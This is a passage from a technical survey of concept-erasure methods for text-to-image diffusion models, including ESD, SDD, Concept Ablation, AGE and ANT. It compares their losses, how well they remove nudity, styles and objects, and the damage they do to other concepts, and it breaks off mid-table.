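Church was the clearest failure, with the classifier still labelling 54.2% of the images as churches after erasure. The edit had removed crosses but left the buildings. Parachutes similarly lost their ribs but often kept their overall shape. Gandikota and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, which sometimes erases only the distinctive details of a large concept.

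Erasing French horns caused the opposite problem. The horns disappeared almost completely, but accuracy on the other nine classes fell by 26.4 percentage points, and their images were visibly distorted. Erasing garbage trucks did nearly as much harm. The paper does not explain why erasing these two classes did so much harm. Some damage to the other classes is expected, because nothing in the loss protects them.

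Erasing churches was the least effective edit and also did the least damage to other classes. But thorough erasure did not always do great damage. Erasing golf balls cut their classification accuracy from 97.4% to 5.8% and lowered accuracy on other classes by 10.5 points, while erasing cassette players, which the model could hardly draw before the edit, lowered it by 20.6 points.

Later papers disagree about how well ESD erases objects. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), ESD was the weakest of the methods compared at erasing objects, and its model still drew churches after being trained not to. UCE was the strongest but did the most damage to other objects. *Erased or Dormant?* reports nearly the reverse. After ESD, the classifier recognised only 0.48% of the erased objects on average, while UCE left 25% of churches and 68.5% of golf balls recognisable.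 Differences this large suggest that results depend heavily on how each group ran the methods, so the 12.6% average from 2023 describes one set of trained models rather than ESD in general.

### Stronger erasure, more damage

Gandikota and colleagues measured how much a higher η adds to both erasure and interference, using models with nudity erased:

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
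|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 roughly halves the remaining nudity, from 17% to 8% of the original amount, but makes the loss of object accuracy almost five times as large. Most of that extra loss comes after η = 3, where nudity falls by only four more percentage points. This makes η = 1 a sensible default, although someone releasing a model to children might accept a greater loss of accuracy to reduce nudity further.

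The objects in this test have no obvious connection with nudity, so the drop in accuracy on them is a side effect of the edit. The percentage of nudity removed is therefore not very informative unless this damage is reported with it, since one method can appear better than another only because its developers chose a stronger setting.

### Synonyms and single artworks

ESD trains on one phrase, so its usefulness depends partly on whether it also suppresses the concept when prompts use other wordings. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by training ESD-x models on five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower that avoid its usual name, such as "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris", then generating 100 images from prompts that named the tower. The tower appeared in 79 of the original model's images and in an average of 38 of the edited models' images.

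Gandikota and colleagues concluded that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase and does not merely overfit to its words. The drop supports this, since even an edit confined to cross-attention affected a name that was not used in training. But the transfer was incomplete, and almost half of the towers still appeared. The experiment also covered only one landmark and did not count how often the edits removed other sights in Paris, which a phrase like "A famous landmark of Paris" might also describe. The researchers report similar results when they erased the usual name and prompted with descriptions, but give no figures.

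The 2023 experiments also included attempts to erase individual paintings that the model had memorised. Removing *The Starry Night* had little effect on Van Gogh's style in general or on other memorised paintings. Erasing several artworks at once did change other memorised artworks, and the effect grew with the number erased. Images of things other than art changed very little.

### The claim about access to weights

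According to the abstract of the ESD paper, the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". This claim is based on a comparison with safety filters and SLD, which a user can switch off. ESD changes the weights, so there is nothing to switch off.

Gandikota and colleagues are more cautious in the paper's introduction, where they say that users cannot "easily" circumvent the erasure, and on their project page, where they describe it as "not easy to circumvent". They still concluded that erasure makes it safe to distribute a model's weights. They published the edited weights for nudity, Van Gogh and the five artists or series from the user study, which allowed others to test the claim.

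The 2023 experiments used only prompts that a person might ordinarily write: an artist's name, an I2P prompt, a COCO caption or the name of an object. The experiments did not test whether unusual inputs or further training could bring an erased concept back, although a user with the weights can try both. The results therefore support only the claim that ESD greatly reduces how often ordinary prompts produce the erased concept. Later experiments, including those in *Erased or Dormant?*, found that further training can restore much of what ESD had suppressed.

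## Safe Self-Distillation: matching the prediction made without a prompt

A few months after ESD appeared, Kim and colleagues proposed Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), which uses a simpler training target. SDD trains the model to make the same prediction for the name of an unwanted concept as it makes for an empty prompt. It does not push the prediction away from the concept, so developers don't have to choose a strength η. SDD also differs from ESD in which model generates the training latents and which model the developer keeps after training.

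### The loss

For a partly denoised latent z_t and a concept c, the loss is

L = ‖ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − sg(ε_θ(z_t, t))‖²

Both predictions come from the student. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", so the optimiser treats the unconditional prediction as a constant and moves only the conditional prediction towards it. Without sg, training could also reduce the loss by moving the unconditional prediction towards the concept. A model trained to erase nudity might then produce it for an empty prompt.

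SDD's target has the same form as ESD's at η = 0, but ESD computes it with a frozen model, while SDD computes it with the student's current weights. The same cross-attention matrices process the concept's name and the empty prompt, so each update can shift the target slightly. No term in the loss keeps the target close to the original model's prediction.

If the student matches its target exactly, its predictions with and without the prompt are the same, as with ESD at η = 0. Guidance then has no difference to amplify, so Kim and colleagues argue that SDD works at any guidance strength. Strictly, this holds only when the prompt is just the concept's name. For longer prompts, SDD, like ESD, relies on the edit generalising.

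### The algorithm

Like ESD-x, SDD trains only the cross-attention layers. It starts with two copies of the original model, the student and an averaged teacher. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The algorithm draws random noise and a random timestep t.
2. The teacher denoises the noise as far as t, using the concept's name as the prompt and a guidance strength of 3. This gives the latent z_t.
3. The student predicts the noise in z_t twice, once with the concept's name and once with an empty prompt.
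4. The optimiser updates the student to reduce the squared difference between the two predictions, with the gradient flowing only through the one made with the name.
5. The teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the student's (m = 0.999).

After 1,500 iterations, the developer keeps the teacher and discards the student. "Teacher" has an unusual meaning here, because this model supplies the latents rather than the target.

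*Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of ten erasure methods, found that training on one graphics card took 97 minutes for SDD and 69 minutes for ESD. UCE, the closed-form method, took nine seconds.

### Why the final model is an average

Because the teacher moves so slowly, the original weights still make up 0.999^1500, or about 22%, of the average after 1,500 iterations.

Because of this lag, the concept fades from the training latents more slowly than in ESD, where the student generates its own latents. Training therefore has more chances to correct the SDD student's predictions on latents that show the concept.

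The lag also limits damage to the teacher, the model the developer keeps. When Kim and colleagues erased Thomas Kinkade's style, the student lost it within 300 iterations, but its images then drifted far from the originals. The teacher took about 1,000 iterations to lose most of the style and still drew the countryside described in the prompt. After they erased Van Gogh, the student turned "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh" into a photograph, while the teacher still produced a painting. Students trained for too long sometimes generated geometric patterns or plain backgrounds. These observations come from sample images, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how much of the final quality is due to averaging.

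In the SDD paper's experiments, ESD removed most nudity within 500 training iterations and then improved little, even when training continued to 2,000. SDD kept improving after 1,000 iterations, and by 2,000 NudeNet flagged almost none of its images.

### The case against negative guidance

Kim and colleagues object that ESD's effect depends on the guidance strength. They also argue that subtracting guidance is not enough to remove a concept. In their nudity test, 20.44% of images generated with a negative prompt were still flagged. But SLD's strongest setting, which also uses negative guidance during sampling, left only 4.30% flagged.

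The difference that ESD subtracts can be unreliable in models retrained to generate images in a few steps. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) compared the direction of this difference in two such models with its direction in their many-step counterparts. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.30 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and 0.07 for FLUX Schnell. SDD's target does not contain this difference, but SDD still uses guidance to generate its latents.

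SDD also does not need an anchor concept. This helps with concepts like "violence" and "nudity", which have no obvious replacement in the way that "Grumpy Cat" can be replaced with "cat".

#### Cancellation between concepts

Kim and colleagues also argue that negative guidance works poorly for several concepts at once, because the concepts' directions can cancel. Suppose that, at one latent, "violence" shifts two numbers in the noise prediction by (0.4, −0.4) and "nudity" shifts them by (−0.3, 0.4). The combined shift is only (0.1, 0), so subtracting it hardly steers the image away from either concept.

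Dropping negative guidance alone does not solve this problem. If a prompt listing every concept gave nearly the same prediction as an empty prompt, SDD's loss would be close to zero and the student would learn very little. Kim and colleagues therefore also changed how the latents are made. At each iteration, the teacher generates a latent from one randomly chosen concept, while the student's prompt in steps 3 and 4 contains the whole list.

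If the latent is turning into a picture of a weapon, cross-attention can give the most weight to "weapons" and little to the rest of the list. In preliminary experiments, latents generated from one concept worked better than latents generated from all 20. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because more detailed prompts produce less varied images. They did not measure cancellation. ESD could also use single-concept latents.

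### The nudity test

For the main test, Kim and colleagues combined the word "body" with the names of the 50 countries with the largest economies, as in "Japan body". They generated 100 images per country, 5,000 in all, and counted the images that NudeNet's whole-image classifier gave an unsafe score above 0.7. They measured side effects on 30,000 COCO captions.

| Model | Images flagged (%) | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score |
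|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.18 | 21.35 | – | 0.2771 |
| Negative prompt | 20.44 | 14.28 | 0.195 | 0.2706 |
| SLD, medium | 70.02 | 17.20 | 0.102 | 0.2689 |
| SLD, strongest | 4.30 | 13.63 | 0.157 | 0.2709 |
| ESD-u-3 | 43.30 | – | – | – |
| ESD-x-3 | 14.32 | 13.81 | 0.159 | 0.2690 |
| SDD | 1.68 | 15.42 | 0.180 | 0.2673 |

SDD left by far the fewest flagged images. The comparison slightly favours SDD because Kim and colleagues chose its training length by checking the prompts for Japan, Germany and the United States, which are also in the test. On the other hand, they gave the sampling methods the target "nudity, sexual" and SDD only "nudity".

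The flagged share also measures more than nudity, because the classifier learned from pornographic images and responds to provocative poses as well as exposed skin. A follow-up paper, *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024), reported the same 74.18% for the original model but found exposed breasts, buttocks, genitals or anuses in only 32.14% of its images.

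SDD changed ordinary images more than ESD-x-3 did, as its higher LPIPS shows, and its images matched their captions slightly less well. Its improvement in FID over the original model probably came from the test setup. Every other edit in the table also improved on the original, whose score of 21.35 is much worse than the 14.50 that Gandikota and colleagues had measured. In the 2024 tests, which used 10,000 captions, SDD scored slightly worse than the original, at 17.36 compared with 16.64.

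### Erasing 20 concepts at once

The second experiment erased all 20 kinds of content on SLD's list. Gandikota and colleagues had already trained an ESD-u model on the same list, although the SDD paper's abstract describes earlier methods as limited to one concept at a time. Kim and colleagues compared SDD with ESD-x-3 rather than with that ESD-u model. They repeated the "[country] body" test and used Q16 to check five images generated for each I2P prompt.

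| Model | "Body" images flagged (%) | I2P images flagged (%) | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.18 | 24.42 | 21.35 | – | 0.2771 |
| Negative prompt | 63.78 | 9.51 | 18.02 | 0.193 | 0.2659 |
| SLD, strongest | 56.78 | 5.19 | 21.73 | 0.438 | 0.2572 |
| ESD-x-3 | 47.38 | 13.04 | 16.41 | 0.204 | 0.2631 |
| SDD | 12.62 | 5.03 | 15.14 | 0.244 | 0.2560 |

Every method removed less nudity when it had to remove 19 other concepts too. The share of images flagged for nudity rose from 1.68% to 12.62% for SDD and from 14.32% to 47.38% for ESD-x-3. SDD still did much better than the other methods on this test, but it scored almost the same as SLD's strongest setting on the I2P prompts. SDD also had the lowest CLIP score in the table, so the broader edit made its images follow ordinary captions less closely.

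The results are consistent with cancellation, but they could have other causes. A long list may be harder to erase than one word, and SDD and ESD-x-3 differ in their targets, latents, training lengths and averaging.

### Which layers to train for nudity

Gandikota and colleagues recommended ESD-u for nudity because prompts often lead to it without naming it. Kim and colleagues found ESD-x much more effective in 2023, but their own later figures point the other way:

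| Test | ESD-x-3 flagged (%) | ESD-u-3 flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues, 2023: I2P sexual-content prompts | 23 | 12 |
| Kim and colleagues, 2023: "[country] body" | 14.32 | 43.30 |
| Kim and colleagues, 2024: "[country] body" | 14.32 | 4.44 |

The two 2023 tests differed in both prompts and detectors. I2P prompts are usually long and indirect, while "Japan body" is short and names the body. According to the 2024 paper, NudeNet flagged only 16.7% of the original model's images even on I2P's sexual-content prompts, compared with 74.18% on the country prompts. Kim and colleagues used only NudeNet, not Q16.

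In the 2024 results, ESD-u-3 did better on the same kind of direct prompt with the same classifier threshold, which counts against the conclusion that ESD-x works better on direct prompts and ESD-u on indirect ones. The figures for the original model and ESD-x-3 are the same in both papers, so the difference probably comes from the ESD-u model that Kim and colleagues trained or from how they ran it. They do not explain the difference.

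Most other evidence also favours ESD-u. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports 296 NudeNet detections on I2P for ESD-u and 466 for ESD-x, and *RealEra* ranks the two the same way. *VisualErase*, which uses a different training objective, reports that changing only the attention projections can be too limited to cover the many forms nudity takes. Training all the layers outside cross-attention removed more nudity but lowered image quality, so *VisualErase* updates only a tenth of the parameters in those layers.

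SDD removes most nudity, at least on the country prompts, by training only the cross-attention layers. In the 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues agree that the original model tends to produce harmful images, but argue that the other layers don't need training to fix this. They suspect that ESD-x falls short because of its target.

### Human Feedback Inversion

The 2024 paper expands this criticism. Removing a concept is ambiguous when nothing specifies its replacement. Taking the red out of a red apple could give a green apple, but "remove red" has no clear meaning without an object. Kim and colleagues argue that negative guidance handles this ambiguity badly and often leaves part of the concept behind. They point out that it was hard to reduce nudity below a certain level with ESD, SLD or negative prompts.

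The proposed remedy, Human Feedback Inversion (HFI), replaces the word for a concept with a learned vector based on human ratings, because a word such as "nudity" may not match what people find objectionable. For nudity, five people gave 650 responses on 450 generated images. A small network learned to predict their judgements from CLIP embeddings and then scored a larger set of images. The 50 highest-scoring images served as examples for textual inversion, which finds the text vector most likely to make the model generate such images.

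SDD then uses this vector instead of the concept's name when the teacher generates latents and when the student makes its conditional prediction. The 2024 version also draws more training timesteps from the middle of the denoising process, where the prompt usually changes the noise prediction most.

On the country prompts, the learned vector lowered the share of flagged images for every method in this table:

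| Method | Flagged with the word "nudity" (%) | Flagged with the learned vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 30.68 | 5.14 |
| ESD-x-3 | 14.32 | 4.18 |
| ESD-u-3 | 4.44 | 0.80 |
| SDD | 2.78 | 0.28 |

Human ratings account for most of SDD's gain. When Kim and colleagues learned the vector from randomly chosen generated images instead, the flagged share was 1.74 percentage points higher. The gains were less consistent for exposed body parts, which became rarer with SDD (from 0.60% to 0.32% of images) but slightly more common with ESD-x-3 (from 2.98% to 3.30%).

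These results weaken the case against negative guidance. ESD-u-3 uses it and came close to SDD even with the word "nudity", and it produced slightly fewer images with exposed body parts (0.48% compared with 0.60%). The learned vector lowered the negative prompt's rate from 30.68% to 5.14% without changing the guidance rule, which means that much of the earlier failure came from the choice of word. SDD's clearer advantage over ESD-u-3 was in ordinary images, where it had better FID, LPIPS and CLIP scores.

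HFI also helped remove artists' styles. Kim and colleagues used a CLIP classifier to attribute images made from prompts naming Van Gogh to one of ten painters. It chose Van Gogh for 95.9% of the original model's images, 20.6% of SDD's and 9.5% of those from SDD with HFI, which is about the rate expected by chance. With SDD alone, the classifier labeled 25.5% of the requested paintings as photographs, and HFI reduced this to 5.1%.

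### An independent comparison

Ren and colleagues tested ESD and SDD on a wider range of concepts. For nudity and harmful content, they used only prompts for which the original model had produced such content in at least four of five attempts. The table gives the share of images in which an automatic detector found the erased concept.

| Erased concept | Original (%) | ESD (%) | SDD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
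| Harmful content | 76.8 | 50.7 | 20.2 |
| Nudity | 81.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Celebrities | 94.1 | 2.2 | 25.5 |
| Copyrighted characters | 97.0 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Objects | 93.4 | 8.2 | 17.4 |

SDD was better at removing broad kinds of content, and ESD at removing specific people, characters and objects. Pushing away from a name may work best when the name refers to one recognisable thing, but the methods differ in more than their training target, because Ren and colleagues used ESD-u for all five categories. Neither method transferred well to Stable Diffusion 3, a later model. On the same kind of nudity prompts, the detection rate fell only from 17.4% to 13.8% with ESD and 13.1% with SDD.

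Ren and colleagues also found that SDD had one of the worst FID scores after erasing nudity, and that it can remove harmless parts of a prompt. After they erased Iron Man, a prompt for him watching fireworks by a lake at night produced neither Iron Man nor the fireworks. SDD's target makes this kind of error plausible because the student learns to treat the concept's name as an empty prompt, and that response can spread to the words around it.

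## Concept Ablation, AGE and ANT: what the model should draw instead

ESD steers a model away from a concept, and SDD trains it to ignore the concept's name, but neither lets the developer choose what the model draws instead. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues introduced a method that does, Concept Ablation, in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), which appeared at about the same time as ESD. The developer names an anchor concept to replace the erased one. A prompt for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, then produces an ordinary cat. Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), from *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, searches for a replacement automatically. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, proposed ANT, which needs no replacement. It preserves the first denoising steps, which set an image's layout, and steers away from the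 concept only in the later steps.

### Concept Ablation

Let c be the prompt "a photo of a Grumpy Cat" and a the prompt "a photo of a cat". Kumari and colleagues want the edited model's images for c to have the same distribution as the original model's images for a. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. They apply it to the whole sequence of latents, from pure noise x_T to the finished x_0:

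KL( p*(x_0, …, x_T | a) ‖ p_θ(x_0, …, x_T | c) )

Three steps turn this into a squared error:

1. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its starting noise multiplied by the probability of each denoising step. Both models start from the same noise, so that factor cancels. The logarithm turns the rest into a sum with one term per step.
2. Each term is the average KL divergence between the two models' distributions for the next latent, given the current latent x_t.
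3. Both distributions are normal with the same fixed variance s², so their divergence is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2s². Each mean combines x_t with the predicted noise. Since x_t is the same for both, only the difference in predicted noise remains.

The result, with w_t as a weight for each timestep, is

w_t ‖ε*(x_t, a, t) − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²

In the earlier worked example, the teacher predicted (0.2, 0.1) unconditionally and (0.6, −0.3) for the concept's name. Suppose it predicts (0.5, −0.1) for "cat". Concept Ablation uses that prediction as the target for "Grumpy Cat", whereas ESD's target at η = 1 is (−0.2, 0.5) and SDD's starts at (0.2, 0.1). If the student matches Concept Ablation's target and its unconditional prediction stays the same, guidance for "Grumpy Cat" gives the same result as guidance for "cat" in the original model.

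Following this formula exactly would mean keeping two networks in memory and running the original model's denoising steps to obtain each latent. Kumari and colleagues avoid both. ChatGPT writes 200 prompts containing "cat", the original model generates 1,000 images from them, and training adds random noise to these images. The student's own weights supply the anchor prediction, on the assumption that its response to "cat" changes little:

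L = w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − sg(ε_θ(x_t, a, t))‖²

Kim and colleagues point out that SDD's loss has the same form as Concept Ablation's, with an empty prompt in place of the anchor. However, Concept Ablation trains on noisy pictures of ordinary cats, while SDD and ESD train on latents generated from the erased concept's name.

#### Model-based and noise-based training

Kumari and colleagues call this version model-based. In their noise-based version, they train the student on deliberately mislabelled pictures, such as an ordinary cat captioned "a photo of a Grumpy Cat". The loss is the usual diffusion loss, whose target is the noise ε added to the picture.

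The two versions have nearly the same goal. The prediction that minimises the noise-based loss is the average of all the noise that could have produced x_t from a cat picture, and an accurate model already predicts that average when prompted with "cat". But a single sample of ε can be far from the average, which makes it a less steady target. This probably explains why the model-based version learned in about 100 steps instead of 200. It also removed the film characters Nemo and R2D2 more thoroughly, so Kumari and colleagues used it for their later experiments. A simpler approach, maximising the diffusion loss on pictures of the erased concept, gradually turned images into noise and damaged related concepts.

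#### Regularisation and choice of layers

The name "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so training on it can change what "cat" produces. Kumari and colleagues therefore add the usual diffusion loss on the anchor pictures with their correct captions. The added loss also helps keep the target stable, since the target is the student's output for "cat".

The Concept Ablation paper compared training the key and value matrices in cross-attention, the text embedding of the concept's name, and the whole U-Net. Training only the embedding erased characters at least as well as training cross-attention, but the edit often failed when the prompt contained a small spelling mistake. Training cross-attention was more robust to misspellings but damaged related concepts slightly more. Training the whole U-Net worked best for memorised images.

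#### Results

Kumari and colleagues tested 16 erasures, covering four characters, four artists and eight memorised images. After erasure, prompts for Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2 produced ordinary cats, dogs, fish and robots. Prompts for Van Gogh, Dalí, Monet and the illustrator Greg Rutkowski produced similar scenes without the artist's style. Related concepts changed little, although Monet's style sometimes deteriorated when Van Gogh's was erased. On COCO captions, the average FID rose only from 16.35 to 16.99.

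An anchor can also help erase a combination of concepts. With "kids" as the anchor for "kids with guns", the images' CLIP similarity to "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52, while their similarity to "kids" barely changed. An extra loss on separate pictures of children and guns preserved the model's ability to draw each on its own.

The clearest figures are for memorised images, which are training pictures that Stable Diffusion reproduces almost exactly when given certain prompts. The anchors here are paraphrases of the prompt that rarely produce the copy. Kumari and colleagues generated images from the paraphrases, discarded any remaining copies and trained the model on the rest. Across the eight prompts, the average share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%, and the highest share for any one prompt after training was 1.5%.

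Concept Ablation was also tested with training images of the erased concept instead of the anchor, which roughly corresponds to reversing the KL divergence. This worked slightly better for styles and slightly worse for characters. With the standard version, a prompt for the "starry night painting" still produced Van Gogh's picture after his style had been erased, so the title had to be erased separately. The reversed version removed such paintings without that extra step.

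The ESD abstract claims security against people who have the weights, but the Concept Ablation paper does not. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that such users can reintroduce a concept, and say they cannot rule out a specially optimised prompt doing the same.

#### A 2024 reproduction

Garg and Tiwari (2024), in *Unmasking the Veil*, repeated the main experiments, aiming to reproduce trends rather than exact scores. They again found that the model-based version worked better than the noise-based one for both Grumpy Cat and Van Gogh.

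Garg and Tiwari also found that the settings for characters could leave brand logos visible. For the Starbucks logo, they trained the whole U-Net with "logo" as the anchor and removed the logo completely. But scores for "logo" also fell, and they suspect the model had learned to remove logos in general.

Indirect descriptions did not bring back R2D2 or Van Gogh's style in their tests. A memorised bitcoin image was erased less thoroughly, and a general sentence about cryptocurrency still produced it. These tests used few images, and the CLIP score is a weak measure of success here. It compares the whole picture with the whole prompt, so it fell only modestly even when a logo was completely gone.

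### AGE: how the replacement affects other concepts

Kumari and colleagues tried two other anchors for Grumpy Cat, "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae" (the cat family), and both worked. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* tested the choice of anchor more widely and found that it strongly affects the concepts a developer wants to keep. All concepts share the same weights, so a large change to one is likely to disturb others. The paper therefore argues against using one fixed replacement, such as an empty prompt, for every erasure.

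#### A graph of side effects

To map these disturbances, the researchers built a test set, NetFive, from 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time, using an empty prompt as the replacement, and generated 500 images of each class. They measured how much less often the class appeared among a ResNet-50 classifier's top five predictions. In the resulting graph, each concept is a node. The weight of the edge from one concept to another is the drop that erasing the first causes in the second.

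Most of the large drops fell within the erased concept's own group. Erasing English springers made the model worse at drawing other spaniels and setters, but it could still draw most vehicles and buildings. Erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. The model got worse at drawing bell cotes and oboes whichever concept was erased, and the original model already drew these two classes less reliably than the rest.

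This locality depends partly on how it is measured. With stricter measures, such as the classifier's top prediction, the researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern, with some damage to distant concepts. In the 2023 ESD experiments, which also used the top prediction, erasing French horns harmed nine unrelated classes.

The researchers next tried seven replacements for each concept they erased:

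- A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the least.
- Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt.
- A broader category, such as "dog" for English springer, still harmed related concepts and sometimes erased less completely.
- A closely related concept of the same kind, such as "Clumber spaniel" for English springer or "moving van" for garbage truck, preserved other concepts best in all five groups.

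The result for broader categories is awkward for Concept Ablation, whose standard anchors are broad ones such as "cat" and "painting".

#### How AGE finds a target

AGE looks for a replacement a that is close to the erased concept c but not a synonym. Leaving out the latent and timestep, it solves

min over θ, max over a: ‖ε_θ(c) − ε*(a)‖² + λ‖ε_θ(a) − ε*(a)‖²

Training changes the student's weights to make this sum smaller. The term ‖ε_θ(c) − ε*(a)‖² makes the erased name produce the replacement, and the term with λ keeps the replacement intact. The search changes a to make the same sum larger. This rules out synonyms, because the predictions for them are already close to those for c. It also favours concepts that the edit has damaged, which are usually close relatives of c.

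In AGE, the replacement can be a blend of vocabulary entries. AGE starts with the 100 entries whose text embeddings are closest to c and learns how much weight to give each, with a setting that favours a few dominant entries. It updates these weights once before each model update, so the target can change during training.

#### Results for AGE

In the main object test, the researchers erased five Imagenette classes at once and checked the other five. They repeated this with four different choices of classes to erase. The table uses the classifier's top prediction.

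| Method | Erased classes not recognised (%) | Other classes recognised (%) | FID on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0 | 78.0 | 16.1 |
| ESD | 95.5 | 41.2 | 17.9 |
| UCE | 100.0 | 23.4 | 19.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| AGE | 98.1 | 73.6 | 16.1 |

AGE erased the classes about as well as Concept Ablation and did far less damage to the other classes. In the nudity test, NudeNet detected exposed body parts in 1.53% of AGE's I2P images, compared with 2.36% for ESD and 9.27% for Concept Ablation. The results for artistic styles were closer. AGE removed styles more thoroughly than UCE, but UCE preserved other artists' styles slightly better.

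AGE's results depend on the vocabulary it searches. With ImageNet's 1,000 class names, the erased classes were missing from the classifier's top five predictions in 93.5% of images. With a list of similar objects written by ChatGPT, the figure was 41.8%. For "church", the search selected "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", which look too much like churches. Close replacements can also leave the model able to draw the erased concept when a prompt words it differently. When prompts used synonyms, AGE suppressed the erased classes in 78.8% of images, compared with 91.5% for ESD.

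In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of anchor separately from AGE. For ten concepts, they kept the erasure method fixed and changed only the type of anchor. Anchors that overlapped with the erased concept suppressed it least, while unrelated anchors suppressed it more but did the most damage elsewhere. The best balance came from what they call sibling exclusive concepts, which belong to the same parent category but lack the erased concept's defining features. Their measure of balance favours gentle edits because it gives no credit for erasure beyond a set threshold, but the result agrees with the NetFive experiments.

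In a larger test of 300 concepts, Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of anchor mattered more for artistic styles and objects than for celebrities. Methods still differ on whether to use sibling concepts as anchors. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses the nearest parent category if a specific one exists, and otherwise a clearly different concept.

### Concepts with no obvious replacement

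Kim and colleagues object that Concept Ablation replaces a concept rather than removing it, and that "violence" and "nudity" have no obvious replacement.

The complaint about substitution applies to every edited model, because each one still draws something in place of the erased concept. SDD uses whatever the model draws for an empty prompt, while an anchor makes the choice of replacement explicit.

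The difficulty of choosing a replacement is a stronger objection, and results for nudity seem to support it. Li and colleagues list 838 detected body parts for Concept Ablation on I2P, more than the original model's 743. But AGE also uses replacements and left less nudity than ESD, so Concept Ablation's result doesn't rule out replacements for nudity. AGE's search produced "model", "drawing" and "toy", which few people would have chosen by hand.

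*TEA* avoids the problem by using anchor prompts to mark the safe side of a boundary, and training does not push the erased concept towards any of them. The standard anchors mention clothing such as dresses or swimwear. In one test, the researchers instead deleted the word for nudity from each prompt, and the erasure still worked. Deletion has limits too, because a prompt about someone taking a bath still suggests nudity without the word.

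"Violence" is even harder because it covers several kinds of scene, and a single anchor would have to suit them all. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, and reports that two existing methods removed only part of this range.

### The objection about layout

The choice of target can also affect pictures unrelated to the erased concept. Hong, Lee and Woo (2023) argue in *All but One* that an edited model should produce nearly the same picture as the original model from the same prompt and starting noise, unless the prompt involves the erased concept. They found that ESD and SDD often rearranged the pictures for unrelated prompts.

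To measure this, they erased nudity and generated images of 1,000 random objects. They compared these with the original model's images using SSIM, which measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images. The table also gives their NudeNet score, where lower means less nudity.

| Method | SSIM (higher is better) | NudeNet score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.69 |
| ESD | 0.231 | 0.04 |
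| SDD | 0.309 | 0.05 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.657 | 0.45 |
| *All but One* | 0.762 | 0.33 |

FID stayed between 13.2 and 14.3 for all four edited models, so it did not reveal the problem. But the two methods that kept layouts stable also left much more nudity. Hong and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal levels of erasure, so part of the difference in SSIM may reflect weaker edits. A changed layout is not always worse, and it matters most to someone who needs to reproduce earlier images.

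Hong and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from matching a concept directly to the unconditional prediction. SDD does this, but ESD at η = 1 has a different target. Hong and colleagues train only the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions, and add a penalty that keeps the unconditional prediction close to the original. They also choose what replaces the concept. For nudity, they subtract "sexual" and add "bikini" and "pants", keeping only the largest values of each signal. The method works less well on painting styles, where it either removes most styles together or hardly changes the one it should erase.

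### ANT: keep the early steps, reverse the later ones

Li and colleagues give another explanation for damaged images. The first denoising steps turn random noise into a plausible layout, and later steps fill in the details. ESD trains the model to move away from the concept at every step, so it can disrupt an image before a layout has formed. When they erased "cat", ESD often produced visual flaws or unrelated content. An anchor prevents this damage only if it suits the scene. MACE, a method for erasing many concepts, used "forest" as the replacement, which worked in simple pictures but made complex scenes incoherent.

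The first test of ANT's idea involved no training. It used normal guidance early in denoising and then reversed the sign, with timesteps counting down from 50 to 1. Reversing at step 45 destroyed the picture's structure, while waiting until step 25 changed only fine details. Reversing at step 35 kept the structure but removed the attribute in the prompt, so a prompt for a doctor, for example, produced a person with a different occupation.

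#### The loss

ANT trains this switch into the model's weights. With d for the difference ε*(x, c, t) − ε*(x, t), and t′ for the timestep of the switch, the targets are:

| Prediction | Before the switch (t > t′) | After the switch (t < t′) |
|---|---|---|
| With the concept's name | ε*(x, t) + ηd | ε*(x, t) − ηd |
| With an empty prompt | ε*(x, t) | ε*(x, t) |

At η = 1, the early target for the concept's name is the original model's prediction for it, (0.6, −0.3) in the worked example, and the later target is ESD's, (−0.2, 0.5). The targets for the empty prompt keep the unconditional prediction fixed, whereas ESD does not constrain it and ACE trains it to move towards the concept. Each update draws one timestep from before the switch and one from after it.

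ANT has to train the early predictions to stay as they were because the model uses the same weights at every timestep. The simpler approach of applying ESD's loss only after the switch would change the early predictions too.

The protected period is short. The switch comes at step 43 for nudity, 40 for celebrities and 47 for artistic styles, so for styles the loss reverses guidance for almost the whole process.

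#### Results for ANT

Li and colleagues combined their loss with MACE to erase 100 celebrities at once. MACE trains a small set of weight changes for each concept, then merges them by solving an equation. They checked the results with a face classifier. The last three rows show results for the same combined setup with different losses.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Other celebrities recognised (%) |
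|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5 | 93.9 |
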